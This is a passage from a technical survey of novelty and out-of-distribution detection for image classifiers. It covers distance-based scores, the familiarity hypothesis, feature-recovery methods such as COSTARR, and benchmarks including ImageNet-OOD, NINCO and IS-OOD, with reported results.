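The best evidence for trained disagreement on new classes comes from *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2020). Its method, ERD, uses a batch of unlabelled images collected while the system is running, some familiar and some from new classes. Each model in the ensemble starts from the same trained classifier. The researchers label the entire batch "cat" for one model, "dog" for another, and so on, then fine-tune each model on its mislabelled batch together with the correctly labelled training set.

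A network takes a long time to learn the label "cat" for a dog in the batch, because the label conflicts with all the correctly labelled dogs, but learns it quickly for a fox, which causes no such conflict. Stopping training early, when accuracy on held-back familiar images peaks, therefore leaves ensemble members that agree on dogs and disagree on foxes. Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a two-layer network when the data form well-separated clusters of similar size, and they observed the same order of learning in deep networks.

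With half of the CIFAR-10 classes held out as new classes, ERD reached an AUROC of 89%, compared with 80% for an ordinary ensemble. At a threshold that caught 95% of the new-class images, ERD accepted 57% of the familiar ones, compared with 39% for the ensemble. With half of the CIFAR-100 classes held out, the AUROC rose only from 78% to 81%. A single network trained to separate the batch from the training set reached AUROCs of 85% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100, so disagreement between the models helped beyond what access to the batch provided.

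These gains are much larger than those from ordinary ensembles, and ERD achieved them on new classes from the same source as the familiar ones. They were possible because half of the batch consisted of images from the classes that ERD then had to detect. Outlier exposure also trains on OOD examples, but someone chooses those in advance. Țifrea and colleagues propose that a hospital could run ERD on each week's X-rays to look for an outbreak, but the first patient with a new disease would arrive before any member of the ensemble had trained on such a scan.

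## Novelty as distance from familiar features

A classifier discards information in its last step. ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features for each photograph, but a version trained on cats and dogs would turn them into two logits, and photographs with very different features can produce the same two logits. Feature-distance detectors therefore compare the features themselves. They assume that a network places familiar things close together and new things somewhere else. If dogs form one cluster and cats another, a fox should land outside both.

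### Four measures of distance

Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed the best-known distance score in 2018. The detector collects the features $\phi(x)$ of all the training photographs and computes the average, $\mu_k$, for each class $k$. It also computes a covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary around their class averages. The distance to class $k$ and the resulting score are

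$$D_k(x)=(\phi(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_k),\qquad s_{\text{Maha}}(x)=-\min_k D_k(x).$$

$D_k$ is the square of the Mahalanobis distance. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write it as a sum over uncorrelated directions:

$$D_k(x)=\sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $a_i$ is how far the input lies from the class average along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of familiar features along that direction.

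Suppose there are only two directions, with variances of 100 and 1. A shift of 10 along the first gives $D_k=10^2/100=1$, so the distance is 1. A shift of 3 along the second gives $D_k=3^2/1=9$, so the distance is 3. The smaller shift produces three times the distance because familiar features rarely vary that much in that direction.

Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance, $D_0$, which treats the whole training set as one cloud with a single average and covariance:

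$$s_{\text{RMD}}(x)=-\min_k\,\big[D_k(x)-D_0(x)\big].$$

It is meant to reduce the influence of directions unrelated to the classes. If all the classes have the same average along the second direction in the example, the variance along it is also 1 for the whole training set. A shift of 3 then adds 9 to both distances and cancels out. This helps if the direction reflects lighting, but it does harm if a new class differs from the old ones only in that direction, which then lies outside what Long and colleagues call the Semantic Difference Space.

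The nearest-neighbour score, kNN, is the straight-line distance from the new input's features to those of the $k$-th closest training example. It uses no averages or covariances, so clusters can have any shape.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features with logits. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most, then measures the length $r$ of the part of the new input's features that lies outside them. After multiplying $r$ by a constant $\alpha$ to bring it to the scale of the logits, it adds the result as an extra logit for "none of these":

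$$p_{\text{novel}}(x)=\frac{e^{\alpha r}}{e^{\alpha r}+\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

With logits of 1 for cat and 3 for dog, an extra logit of 2 gives a novelty probability of 0.24, and an extra logit of 5 gives 0.87.

On standard tests these scores usually beat MSP. Janiak and colleagues compared them on twelve large image models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, using five sets of novel images. The average FPR@95 was 52.7% for MSP, 40.1% for kNN and 38.2% for ViM. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of score, since ViM's figure ranged from 25.0% to 53.0% across models.

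Those averages mix difficult new classes with close-ups of textures. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, sorted their tests by how far the novel images were from the familiar ones. On convolutional networks, scores based on the classifier's margin between classes did best on near-OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images grew more different. The order changed on fine-tuned vision transformers, where scores based on what a reconstruction of the features leaves out, such as ViM, were among the best. This variation is partly predictable from how tightly the training features cluster, and the researchers used measurements of that clustering to recommend a shortlist of detectors for a new network without any OOD data.

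### Features that match, and differences that count for little

A distance score can miss a new class because the class's features match those of a familiar class or differ from them only in directions that the score weights lightly.

Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its features for dogs overlapped so heavily with its features for those classes that the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. The network was 95% accurate on its three classes, so poor training was not the cause. No other distance measure could have detected dogs well from these features.

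Li and colleagues measured how much error each cause produces in four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, using ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as the novel sets. They counted a linear probe's shortfall from a perfect AUROC as the error from matching features. They then found the main directions of variation in the familiar and novel features together and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever number gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the probe, so most of the avoidable error came from directions that should not have counted.

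Distance can become a much worse detector when it includes many directions in which a new class doesn't differ from a familiar one. Suppose the features vary independently with a variance of 1 in every direction, and the new class is shifted by 3 in one of them. Measuring distance from the familiar class's mean in that direction alone gives an AUROC of about 97%. Now add 999 directions in which the two classes are identical. The squared distance of a familiar input averages 1,000 and typically varies by about 45, while the shift adds only 9. Although the shift is unchanged, the AUROC falls to about 56%.

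Choosing the right directions requires examples of the novel inputs. In one of the vision transformers, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist significantly worse. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are designed to discount irrelevant directions using only familiar data. On ImageNet-OOD, they improved detection for the two ResNets, but negligibly or not at all for the other networks.

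There does not seem to be a general rule for which directions are useful. When Janiak and colleagues removed directions in order of variance, some models needed only a few of them to reach their best performance, and others needed most of them. One vision transformer did best using mainly the directions with the least variance.

Straight-line distance has the opposite bias to Mahalanobis distance. In a space of thousands of dimensions, even the nearest training example is usually some way off in the high-variance directions, and these ordinary differences can swamp a small but unusual shift elsewhere. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, study this in networks trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. They prove that

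$$W_1\big(s_{\text{kNN}}(\text{familiar}),\,s_{\text{kNN}}(\text{novel})\big)\;\le\;\varepsilon+4\tau^2.$$

The left-hand side is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount you would have to move the familiar scores to match the distribution of the novel ones. On the right, $\varepsilon$ is the difference between familiar and novel features within the few directions that separate the classes, and $\tau^2$ limits the average squared length of the features outside those directions. If both are small, the familiar and novel scores must have nearly the same distribution.

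Mahalanobis distance magnifies the small differences by dividing by the variance, but a variance close to zero would also magnify noise without limit. In practice, engineers therefore add a constant to every variance, which also limits how much a real difference can count. Yang and colleagues found that novel images had slightly more of their features outside the class directions than familiar ones in 38 of 40 comparisons on ordinary networks, but the difference was too small for standard scores to use. Training the networks to keep more of the other directions reduced FPR@95 by 11 to 13 points for the distance scores on far-OOD images. Detection of unseen classes from the same kind of image stayed about the same or improved slightly.

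Other researchers add terms to the score. *MahaVar* (2026) adds the variance of an input's distances to the different classes, because a familiar input tends to be close to one class and far from the rest. A fox that lands among the dogs and far from every other class would show the same pattern. On its own, the variance detected novelty less well than the distance to the nearest class.

### The familiarity hypothesis

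Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, offer an account of what these networks detect when they succeed. They argue that a detector mostly responds to the absence of familiar features and hardly at all to the presence of new ones. Their argument concerns the largest logit, which they found to be a better score than more elaborate alternatives. Each logit is a weighted sum of features,

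$$z_k=\sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j,$$

The dog logit is a weighted sum of features (leaving out a constant). Suppose one feature responds to fur and another to floppy ears. An aeroplane activates neither, so its dog logit is low even if no feature responds to wings.

Alternatively, wings might activate a feature with a negative weight for "dog" and lower the logit directly. To distinguish these explanations, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven others, including cats and buses. To identify the features that depend on the object, they blurred the object in each familiar picture, left the background sharp, and recorded which features rose or fell. They then calculated how much each group of features lowered the top logit in 857 pictures of held-out objects, compared with its average for familiar pictures.

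In the picture that scored as most novel, features that normally count in favour of the class were less active, which lowered the logit by 6.2. Features that count against the class, and grow stronger when something expected is missing, lowered it by another 1.1. Features that would signal an unexpected object contributed only 0.13. Across all 857 pictures, the features that count in favour of the class explained nearly all the variation in the score. In the pictures that looked least novel, those features were more active than average for familiar objects, as one would expect when a fox resembles a dog.

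A simpler count on CIFAR-10, with six classes used for training and four held out, gave a consistent result. About ten features had an activation above 1 for a familiar image, compared with about six for a novel one.

Dietterich and Guyer predicted that hiding a familiar object would make it look novel. When they blurred the familiar objects, the AUROC fell from 67.1% to 54.0%, so the detector could barely tell a hidden familiar object from a new one. They also predicted that learning more features would improve detection. To test this, they chose ten CIFAR-100 classes as familiar and ten as novel, then added the other 80 classes to the training data. The AUROC rose from 75.7% to 88.6%, even though the score still used only the logits of the ten familiar classes.

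They also predicted that the largest logit would beat the Mahalanobis score, because each logit uses only features relevant to its class while Mahalanobis distance applies one set of weights to all of them. In every test below, the novel images were held-out classes:

| Familiar classes from | Largest logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.7% | 54.0% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 81.4% | 45.4% |
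| ImageNet-1K, easier new classes | 81.8% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet-1K, harder new classes | 73.2% | 51.5% |

This supports the hypothesis less strongly than the blurring experiment does, because Mahalanobis distance can fail for other reasons. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite later work in which rescaling all feature vectors to the same length fixed much of the method's poor performance on ImageNet. Even so, the gap is large, and the extra 80 classes did not close it, since the Mahalanobis score with them reached only 58.8% on CIFAR-100.

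The hypothesis implies that a novelty detector would miss a fox in a photograph that also contains a dog, because the dog supplies all the familiar features and keeps the dog logit high. Dietterich and Guyer did not run this experiment, but they suggest first locating the objects in a picture and then scoring each one separately. That requires an object finder that also detects unfamiliar objects. They would like detectors of generally "interesting" image content, so that a region that stands out but activates few known features would trigger a warning.

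A new class that shares most of its features with an old one is hard to detect even when it is alone in the picture. *SphOR* (2025) uses the term "familiarity trap" for cases where a model confuses a new class with a similar known one, often with high confidence. A score based only on missing features gives little evidence that such a class is new.

### Adding evidence of something new

If detectors ignore new features, the obvious repair is to count those too. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, use a type of network called B-cos, in which the whole computation for a given image reduces to a single linear map. The map shows which parts of the input the network used. Their novelty score is

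$$1-\cos\angle\big(\text{explanation},\,x\big),$$

where the angle is between the input and the network's explanation of it, both written as lists of numbers. A large angle means that the network left much of the input unexplained. They add this to an ordinary nearest-neighbour distance.

They report that the addition reduced missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult tests. The gain in AUROC was smaller. On a test that pairs each CIFAR-10 class with the CIFAR-100 classes most like it, their method reached 91.1%, compared with 89.4% for the strongest earlier method, which uses only familiar features. On damaged industrial products, the figures were 89.3% and 86.4%, although a specialised method reached 99.1%. They compared the explanation with the pixels for scratches and stains, but with features from a late layer of the network for closely related classes, so in the second case anything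 the earlier layers had dropped could not count as unexplained.

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) recovers information that a classifier computes and then discards, because each logit multiplies many features by weights close to zero. Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize dogs and ducks, and has one feature for fur and one for a bill. An average dog has fur 3 and bill 0, and the dog logit uses a weight of 1 for fur and 0 for the bill. A platypus with fur 3 and bill 3 gets the same dog logit as an average dog, because the zero weight removes the bill from the calculation.

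COSTARR joins the original features to the weighted ones and compares the combined list, $C_m$, with its average over the training images of the winning class $m$:

$$S(x)=\lambda_m\cdot\tfrac12\big(1+\cos\angle(C_m,\bar C_m)\big).$$

Here $\lambda_m$ is the top logit rescaled between 0 and 1. The combined list is (3, 0, 3, 0) for the average dog and (3, 3, 3, 0) for the platypus. The cosine between the two lists is 0.82, which reduces the platypus's score by 9% compared with the dog's.

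The effect can be much larger in practice. For one ImageNet class, familiar images had an average top logit of 8.96, and the novel images most confidently assigned to that class averaged 8.14. Their COSTARR scores were 0.647 and 0.369. Rabinowitz and colleagues measured overall performance with a figure that rewards both correct labels on familiar images and rejection of novel ones. These were the results on NINCO, a set of new classes screened to exclude anything from ImageNet-1K:

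| Score | ResNet-50 | Hiera-H (a large vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| PostMax, the previous best method | 62.4% | 78.4% |
| Weighted features only | 36.5% | 80.7% |
| Original features only | 68.1% | 80.9% |
| COSTARR | 69.9% | 81.2% |

COSTARR beat the older methods, but on the larger network, using either kind of feature alone worked almost as well as using both. Comparing an image with the average for its class seems to have mattered more on that network than combining the two kinds of feature.

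The features that COSTARR recovers are also ones the network had a reason to learn. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that every feature has a high weight for at least one class. The platypus stands out because the training data included ducks. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs might have no feature for a bill, so COSTARR would have nothing to recover.

### Red ink and black ink

Inputs that look more like the training data can be farther from it in features, and so easier to detect. Anthony and colleagues trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using photographs without ink marks, and then tested whether detectors flagged photographs with ink on the skin. Red ink looks more like the reddish-brown lesions than black ink does, but the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink.

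The invisible gorilla effect is named after an experiment in which people counting the passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to see someone in a black gorilla suit. People are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching for.

The 31.5% figure compares red ink with the worst colour. The AUROC was 77.0% for red and 63.6% for black, purple and green combined. Only 22 photographs had red ink, compared with 839 with black, so the red images may have differed in other ways.

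To rule that out, the researchers edited photographs containing colour charts, the printed patches that some doctors place beside a lesion. When they recoloured red, orange and yellow charts black, leaving the rest of the photograph alone, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell from 96.7% to 93.8%. When they changed the other charts to the colour of a lesion, it rose from 95.4% to 96.1%. So colour has an effect of its own, but in this test it was far smaller than the difference between inks.

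In a test on chest X-rays, Anthony and colleagues changed the training data instead. The networks had to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright. When small squares were added to the test images, detection of the squares fell by an average of 6.3% as they went from very bright to very dark. Anthony and colleagues then darkened the heart in every training image and trained new networks. With these networks, detection fell by 4.3% as the squares went from very dark to very bright. This is the strongest evidence that the effect depends on the features the network learned to use, because the squares were the same both times.

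The study covered 40 detection methods and 7 benchmarks. On the real skin photographs, methods that use features from inside the network lost 7.1 points on average when the colour was unlike a lesion's, while methods based on the classifier's output or last layer lost 1.5. A smaller loss did not always mean better detection. MSP's AUROC hardly changed with the colour of a chart, but it was only 55% to 57%, compared with over 95% for Mahalanobis. With ink in colours unlike a lesion's, MSP did better than Mahalanobis, scoring 68.7% against 63.6%.

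The results also depended on which layer the features came from. In some layers, red ink was no easier to detect than black or purple. The researchers report the best layer for each type of mark, but nobody could choose that layer without having seen such marks.

Their explanation is the weighting in Mahalanobis distance. In one layer of the skin network, the directions that best distinguished the colours of ink tended to be those in which familiar images already varied a lot, with a correlation of 0.47. A large change of colour may therefore count for little, like the shift of 10 in a direction with a variance of 100, which counts as only 1. The correlation is moderate and doesn't prove that the weighting causes the effect.

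The proposed fix is to remove such directions from the features before measuring distance. Anthony and colleagues used photographs with colour charts to find the five directions that best separated lesion-like colours from the others. Deleting the same directions for the ink photographs narrowed the gap between colours for several distance methods, but not all. The directions therefore carried over from charts to ink, but finding them required OOD images sorted by colour. Varying the colours at random during training gave inconsistent results, and a strong version reduced the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

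Most of these tests involve covariate shift. Ink or a chart beside a lesion does not change whether the lesion is malignant, but a warning is still useful because the classifier's accuracy fell by about 20 points with purple ink and 9 with black. Only two benchmarks contain new meanings. In both, researchers trained a network to recognise several kinds of product defect, then tested it on ink stains, a kind it had never seen. The Mahalanobis score reached 71.9% for red stains on pills and 68.7% for yellow ones, and 69.8% for black stains on metal nuts and 58.3% for blue ones. In the nut results, black is labelled as the colour closer to the metal, but blue is slightly closer by the paper's own colour measurements. The pills, with 12 red stains and 6 yellow ones, are therefore the only clear evidence that the effect extends to a new kind of defect.

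## Tests that keep appearance fixed while the class changes

A fair test of whether a detector can recognise new meaning needs familiar and novel images that differ in class and in as little else as possible. An ink stain, for example, changes a product photograph's colours as well as its meaning, so a detector can catch it by colour alone. Benchmark designers usually draw both sets of images from one collection, so that cameras, cropping and compression are the same for both. They then have the harder job of removing any "novel" image that also fits a familiar class.

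### From held-out classes to ImageNet

Ahmed and Courville held out one CIFAR-10 class at a time, because a single fixed split might favour one detector. For finer distinctions, they proposed five groups of ImageNet-1K classes: 12 kinds of hound, 10 of car, 9 of snake, 6 of spider and 6 of fungus. For example, a network trained on five kinds of spider must detect the sixth as new. They also trained their classifiers on a side task, predicting how far a picture had been rotated. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.9% to 96.5%, and they report that it also improved detection of held-out classes. Rotation prediction did badly as the only training task in the tests of label blindness, but here the network was also trained on class labels.

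Many researchers test novelty detectors by pairing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. Both contain 32×32 photographs from the same pool of web images, but their classes differ. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 91.8% for a method that also uses language. Results on such small images and short class lists may be a poor guide to performance in realistic settings, so researchers moved the harder tests to ImageNet.

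ImageNet-1K takes its thousand classes from the roughly 21,000 in ImageNet-21K, so the remaining classes can be used as novel ones. ImageNet-O, an early test of this kind, consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 confidently mislabelled, which makes it hardest for confidence-based scores. The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) of Vaze and colleagues selects classes by their position in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree from general to specific. Its hard half, SSB-hard, contains the classes closest to those in ImageNet-1K.

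A test class can have a new name and still contain familiar objects. ImageNet-O includes photographs of pastry dough, although "dough" is an ImageNet-1K class. Another benchmark counts "basin" as new, but many photographs of basins could be labelled "lakeside", which is a familiar class. In 2023 Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected samples of the popular test sets and found familiar objects in them, so they built NINCO, a test set in which they checked every image. However, NINCO's images come from outside ImageNet, so a detector may again respond to an image's source rather than its class.

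### Building ImageNet-OOD

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD in 2023 from the same source as ImageNet-1K and checked it by hand. They started with a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K and removed every ImageNet-1K class, along with all broader and narrower classes in WordNet. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because it includes ice cream, an ImageNet-1K class.

WordNet was not useful for living things. For example, it does not link "herbivore" to cattle, a familiar class, even though photographs labelled "herbivore" show cattle. The researchers therefore dropped everything under "organism". Their final list still has a few plants and people, such as onions and nurses, but no animals, so the test cannot include a fox or any other case of one animal species being mistaken for another.

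Yang and colleagues also allowed for classifiers that learn categories broader than their labels, such as "animal" instead of "dog". They used WordNet to find the most general categories that would still separate the ImageNet-1K classes, and removed candidates that fell inside them.

People had to check the remaining 5,074 candidate classes. Comparing each with a thousand familiar classes would have taken over five million comparisons, so the researchers compared only classes with the same direct parent in WordNet, such as ovens and microwaves. That left 13,831 pairs, which took 20 hours to compare, and removing mislabelled images took six more. The researchers rejected the viola because it is almost impossible to tell from a violin without seeing the two side by side, and the Aqualung because nearly every photograph of one shows a scuba diver, which is a familiar class. The finished set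 has 31,807 images from 637 classes, from fried eggs to capacitors.

### Little gain over the simplest score

Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. For comparison they used OpenImage-O, a set of new classes from a different collection, where appearance differs more. In a third test the familiar images were sketches of ImageNet-1K objects, and the novel ones were ImageNet-OOD photographs. A good detector of new classes should rate the sketches as more familiar. These were the average AUROC figures:

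| Score | Photographs, OpenImage-O | Photographs, ImageNet-OOD | Sketches, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 38.0% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 36.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |

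(Max-Cosine uses only the angle between an image's features and a class's weights. ASH-B deletes most of the features before computing the logits, and ReAct caps unusually large ones.)

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, it fell 0.3 points behind MSP, and the best score, Max-Cosine, led MSP by only 0.9. To explain the difference, the researchers looked at the pictures on which the newer scores and MSP disagreed most. ViM tended to flag pictures that resemble textures, and ASH-B those containing text. OpenImage-O appears to have more pictures in such unusual styles, so part of the apparent progress in detecting new classes came from detecting unusual styles.

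Every score fell below 50% in the third test, so a random photograph of an unknown object usually scored as more familiar than a random sketch of a known one. MSP came closest to 50%. The two distance scores did worst, in line with Dietterich and Guyer's results on held-out classes. Yang and colleagues also found that an ostrich scored as novel on the newer scores when they zoomed in on it, and that some scores respond to blur even in untrained networks.

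### New classes or likely mistakes

Whether a warning about a sketch is a false alarm depends on what the warning is for. In new-class detection, only an image from a class absent from training counts as novel. That suits someone looking for undiscovered species or collecting new training data. In failure detection, any image the classifier labels wrongly should raise a warning, even if it shows a familiar class, and a correctly labelled sketch should not. A hospital that wants a doctor to see every scan the classifier would misread needs failure detection.

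A classifier is always wrong about a new class, so detecting new classes and detecting failures both require a warning there. The two goals differ only on familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, but this is enough to reverse the ranking of detectors. With ImageNet-1K as the familiar set and ImageNet-OOD as the novel one, the largest logit beat MSP by 0.7 points at detecting new classes but lost by 2.8 points at detecting failures (84.1% against 86.9%). MSP was the best failure detector in all five pairings that Yang and colleagues tried.

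The reason becomes clear if you split the familiar images by whether the classifier labelled them correctly. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$, the AUROC for new classes is

$$A_{\text{new}}=a\,A_{\text{right}}+(1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $A_{\text{right}}$ is the chance that a correctly labelled familiar image gets a more familiar score than a novel one, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same chance for a wrongly labelled familiar image. For MSP the two figures were 86.9% and 54.7%. For the largest logit they were 86.3% and 61.8%. A classifier that is right 76% of the time then gives

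$$0.76\times 86.9+0.24\times 54.7=79.2,\qquad 0.76\times 86.3+0.24\times 61.8=80.4.$$

The largest logit was slightly worse than MSP at separating correctly labelled photographs from new objects. It did better overall only because it scored the classifier's mistakes as more familiar. That suits a species hunter, since a mislabelled dog still belongs to a known class, but it makes mistakes harder for the hospital to detect. When Yang and colleagues tested how well each score separated right labels from wrong ones, the largest logit scored 77.7% and MSP 86.4%.

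The distinction matters because papers on new-class detection have often justified it as a way to prevent failures. When the detectors' thresholds were set to catch 75% of ImageNet-OOD, MSP also flagged 18% of the ordinary photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, and ViM flagged 22%. On ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted photographs, MSP flagged 54% of the correctly labelled images and ViM flagged 85%. Replacing MSP with ViM would have discarded many more correct answers without catching any more new objects.

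### Degrees of novelty

Removing doubtful classes makes a test cleaner, but it also removes the borderline cases between familiar and new. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the problem to the sorites paradox. If grains are taken from a heap of sand one at a time, no single grain marks the point where it stops being a heap. Likewise, there is no sharp boundary between "African elephant" and "African bush elephant", or exact share of an athlete's photograph that the familiar class "T-shirt" must fill before the picture counts as familiar. They prefer to measure how far an image has shifted from the familiar classes rather than label it familiar or new.

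One such measure is the number of steps between two classes in the WordNet tree. But this distance measures how words are related, and classes that are far apart in the tree, such as basin and lakeside, look the same in many photographs. Another benchmark, by Galil and colleagues, grades new classes by how hard they are for existing models to detect. Long and colleagues object that those models were trained only on the familiar data, so they may be unreliable on anything else.

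Their own benchmark, IS-OOD, measures shifts with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They wrote captions that combined an ImageNet-21K label with a style or type of image. Then they learned to rotate CLIP's features so that the first half of the numbers depends mainly on the label and the second half mainly on the style. Because CLIP represents captions and pictures in the same way, the rotation also works on photographs. A picture's semantic shift is its distance, in the first half, from the tenth-nearest ImageNet-1K picture, and its covariate shift is the same distance in the second half. As a check, they classified ImageNet-1K pictures using each half alone. The first half gave the right label 67.5% of the time, close to the 70.1% for the full features, and the second half was right 7.3% of the time.

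Eight levels of semantic shift and eight of covariate shift divide 11.6 million ImageNet-21K pictures into 64 groups. With a ResNet-50, the AUROC of most scores rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest level of semantic shift to the highest. MSP gained about 5.6 points per level of semantic shift and lost about 2 per level of covariate shift, so meaning seemed to matter more than appearance.

ImageNet-OOD, by contrast, had found that the detectors energy, ViM and ReAct caught paintings, toys and other renderings of known objects more easily than new classes when both lay equally far from ImageNet-1K as a whole. Yang and colleagues had measured that distance with a separate network.

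The two results are more compatible than they look. ImageNet-21K contains few drastic changes of style, so its levels of covariate shift cover a narrow range. When Long and colleagues generated 320,000 synthetic pictures in 51 styles, including papercut and stained glass, more covariate shift made detection easier for five of the eight scores. The Mahalanobis score gained 2.9 points per level of covariate shift and 2.7 per level of semantic shift. IS-OOD also treats every test picture as novel, so it can show whether an odd style makes a new object easier or harder to detect, but not how often familiar objects in odd styles cause false alarms, which was the main problem in the sketch test.

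IS-OOD also has a more basic problem with isolating meaning, because only 898 of the 11.6 million pictures combine the highest level of semantic shift with the lowest level of covariate shift. New things usually look different as well, at least by CLIP's measure. This helps detectors in ordinary use, but it leaves very few natural examples of new classes that look familiar.

### Easy tests, hard tests and one with nothing to find

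The linear probes that measure what a network's features contain give another way to grade a test. In their work on the Semantic Difference Space, Long and colleagues trained such a separability probe on half of each of several popular test sets, and compared it with ten ordinary detectors on a ResNet-50. (The figure for each detector is its AUROC, and the table gives the best of the ten.)

| Novel set | Probe | Best detector |
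|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| Textures | 99.3% | 97.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| SSB-hard | 96.8% | 77.2% |
| NINCO | 93.6% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 66.5% | 58.9% |

The tests with iNaturalist and Textures are nearly solved, so they can hardly distinguish one good detector from another. ImageNet-V2 has no new classes to find, because it consists of new photographs of the same thousand classes, collected to imitate the original set. The probe's low score there is therefore the right result, and it also shows that the probe does not separate just any two sets of photographs.

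The gap between probe and detector is widest on SSB-hard. Switching detectors does not reliably close it, because their ranking changes with the network. SCALE, which rescales a network's activations, was the best of the ten detectors on SSB-hard with ResNet-50, at 77.2%. With a vision transformer it fell to 55.2%, and relative Mahalanobis distance led with 72.7%. The probe's score hardly changed, at 96.3%.

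The gap may not reflect information that a better score could extract. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) also fitted linear rules to features, using both familiar and novel images. When they fitted a rule to half of a novel set and tested it on the other half, it averaged an AUROC of 98.9% across 11 ImageNet networks. When they fitted it to all the novel sets but one and tested it on that one, the average fell to 91.7%. On networks trained on CIFAR-100, it fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the 80.8% reached by a simple score fitted without any novel images.

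The rule had therefore learned a good deal about particular novel sets, and the separability probe may do the same. What they learn may concern the meaning of the images rather than differences in cropping or resolution. Lee and Kang found that a rule lost several times more when its inputs showed which familiar class an image was close to than when they gave only summaries of the distances, without class names. A rule might learn, for example, that one novel set is full of things that resemble musical instruments, which wouldn't help with a set of unfamiliar foods. If the probe learns such facts too, its 96.8% on SSB-hard shows what a detector could do after seeing examples of the new classes, and we should expect less from a detector that has seen none.

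Fitting very few parameters avoids the problem. Lee and Kang followed the common practice of choosing a single constant using the novel images that a benchmark sets aside for tuning, and they found no loss.

### The best scores of 2025 and 2026

Most recent papers use OpenOOD, a standard collection of tests. For ImageNet-1K, its near-OOD datasets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and its far-OOD datasets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O (*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, 2026). ImageNet-OOD is not among them, though some papers add it. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines it with NINCO and ImageNet-O to test semantic shift.

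With networks of ordinary size, progress on SSB-hard has been slow. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares existing detectors. On one network, relative Mahalanobis distance did best, with AUROCs of 72.9% on SSB-hard and 87.3% on NINCO. MSP had 68.9% and 78.1%, and energy only 58.8% and 66.0%. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) adapts a measure of how diverse a collection is. On Swin-T, a small vision transformer, its score lowered FPR@95 from MSP's 61.2% to 41.9% on NINCO, and from 80.9% to 70.0% on SSB-hard, where the detector still accepts seven in ten images.

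Larger networks with more training do much better on NINCO. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 scores on eight classifiers, from ResNet-50 up to a network with seven billion parameters. Its figures imply that the best score on EVA02-L, one of the large networks, accepted at most about 21% of the NINCO images, compared with 41.9% on Swin-T.

Some of that gain may come from networks that have already been trained on the "new" classes. Five of the eight, including EVA02-L, had trained on ImageNet-21K's labels before the researchers' tests, and that list is long enough that it probably includes some of NINCO's classes. The overlap is clearer for SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD, which take their new classes from ImageNet-21K. A network that was trained to recognise "saucepot" as a class, and then trained on a list without it, probably still has features for saucepots.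 Dietterich and Guyer saw a similar benefit when they added 80 extra classes to training. A high score still accurately measures how well such a system rejects saucepots, but it is weaker evidence of how well the system would reject an object that was never labelled in the network's training data.

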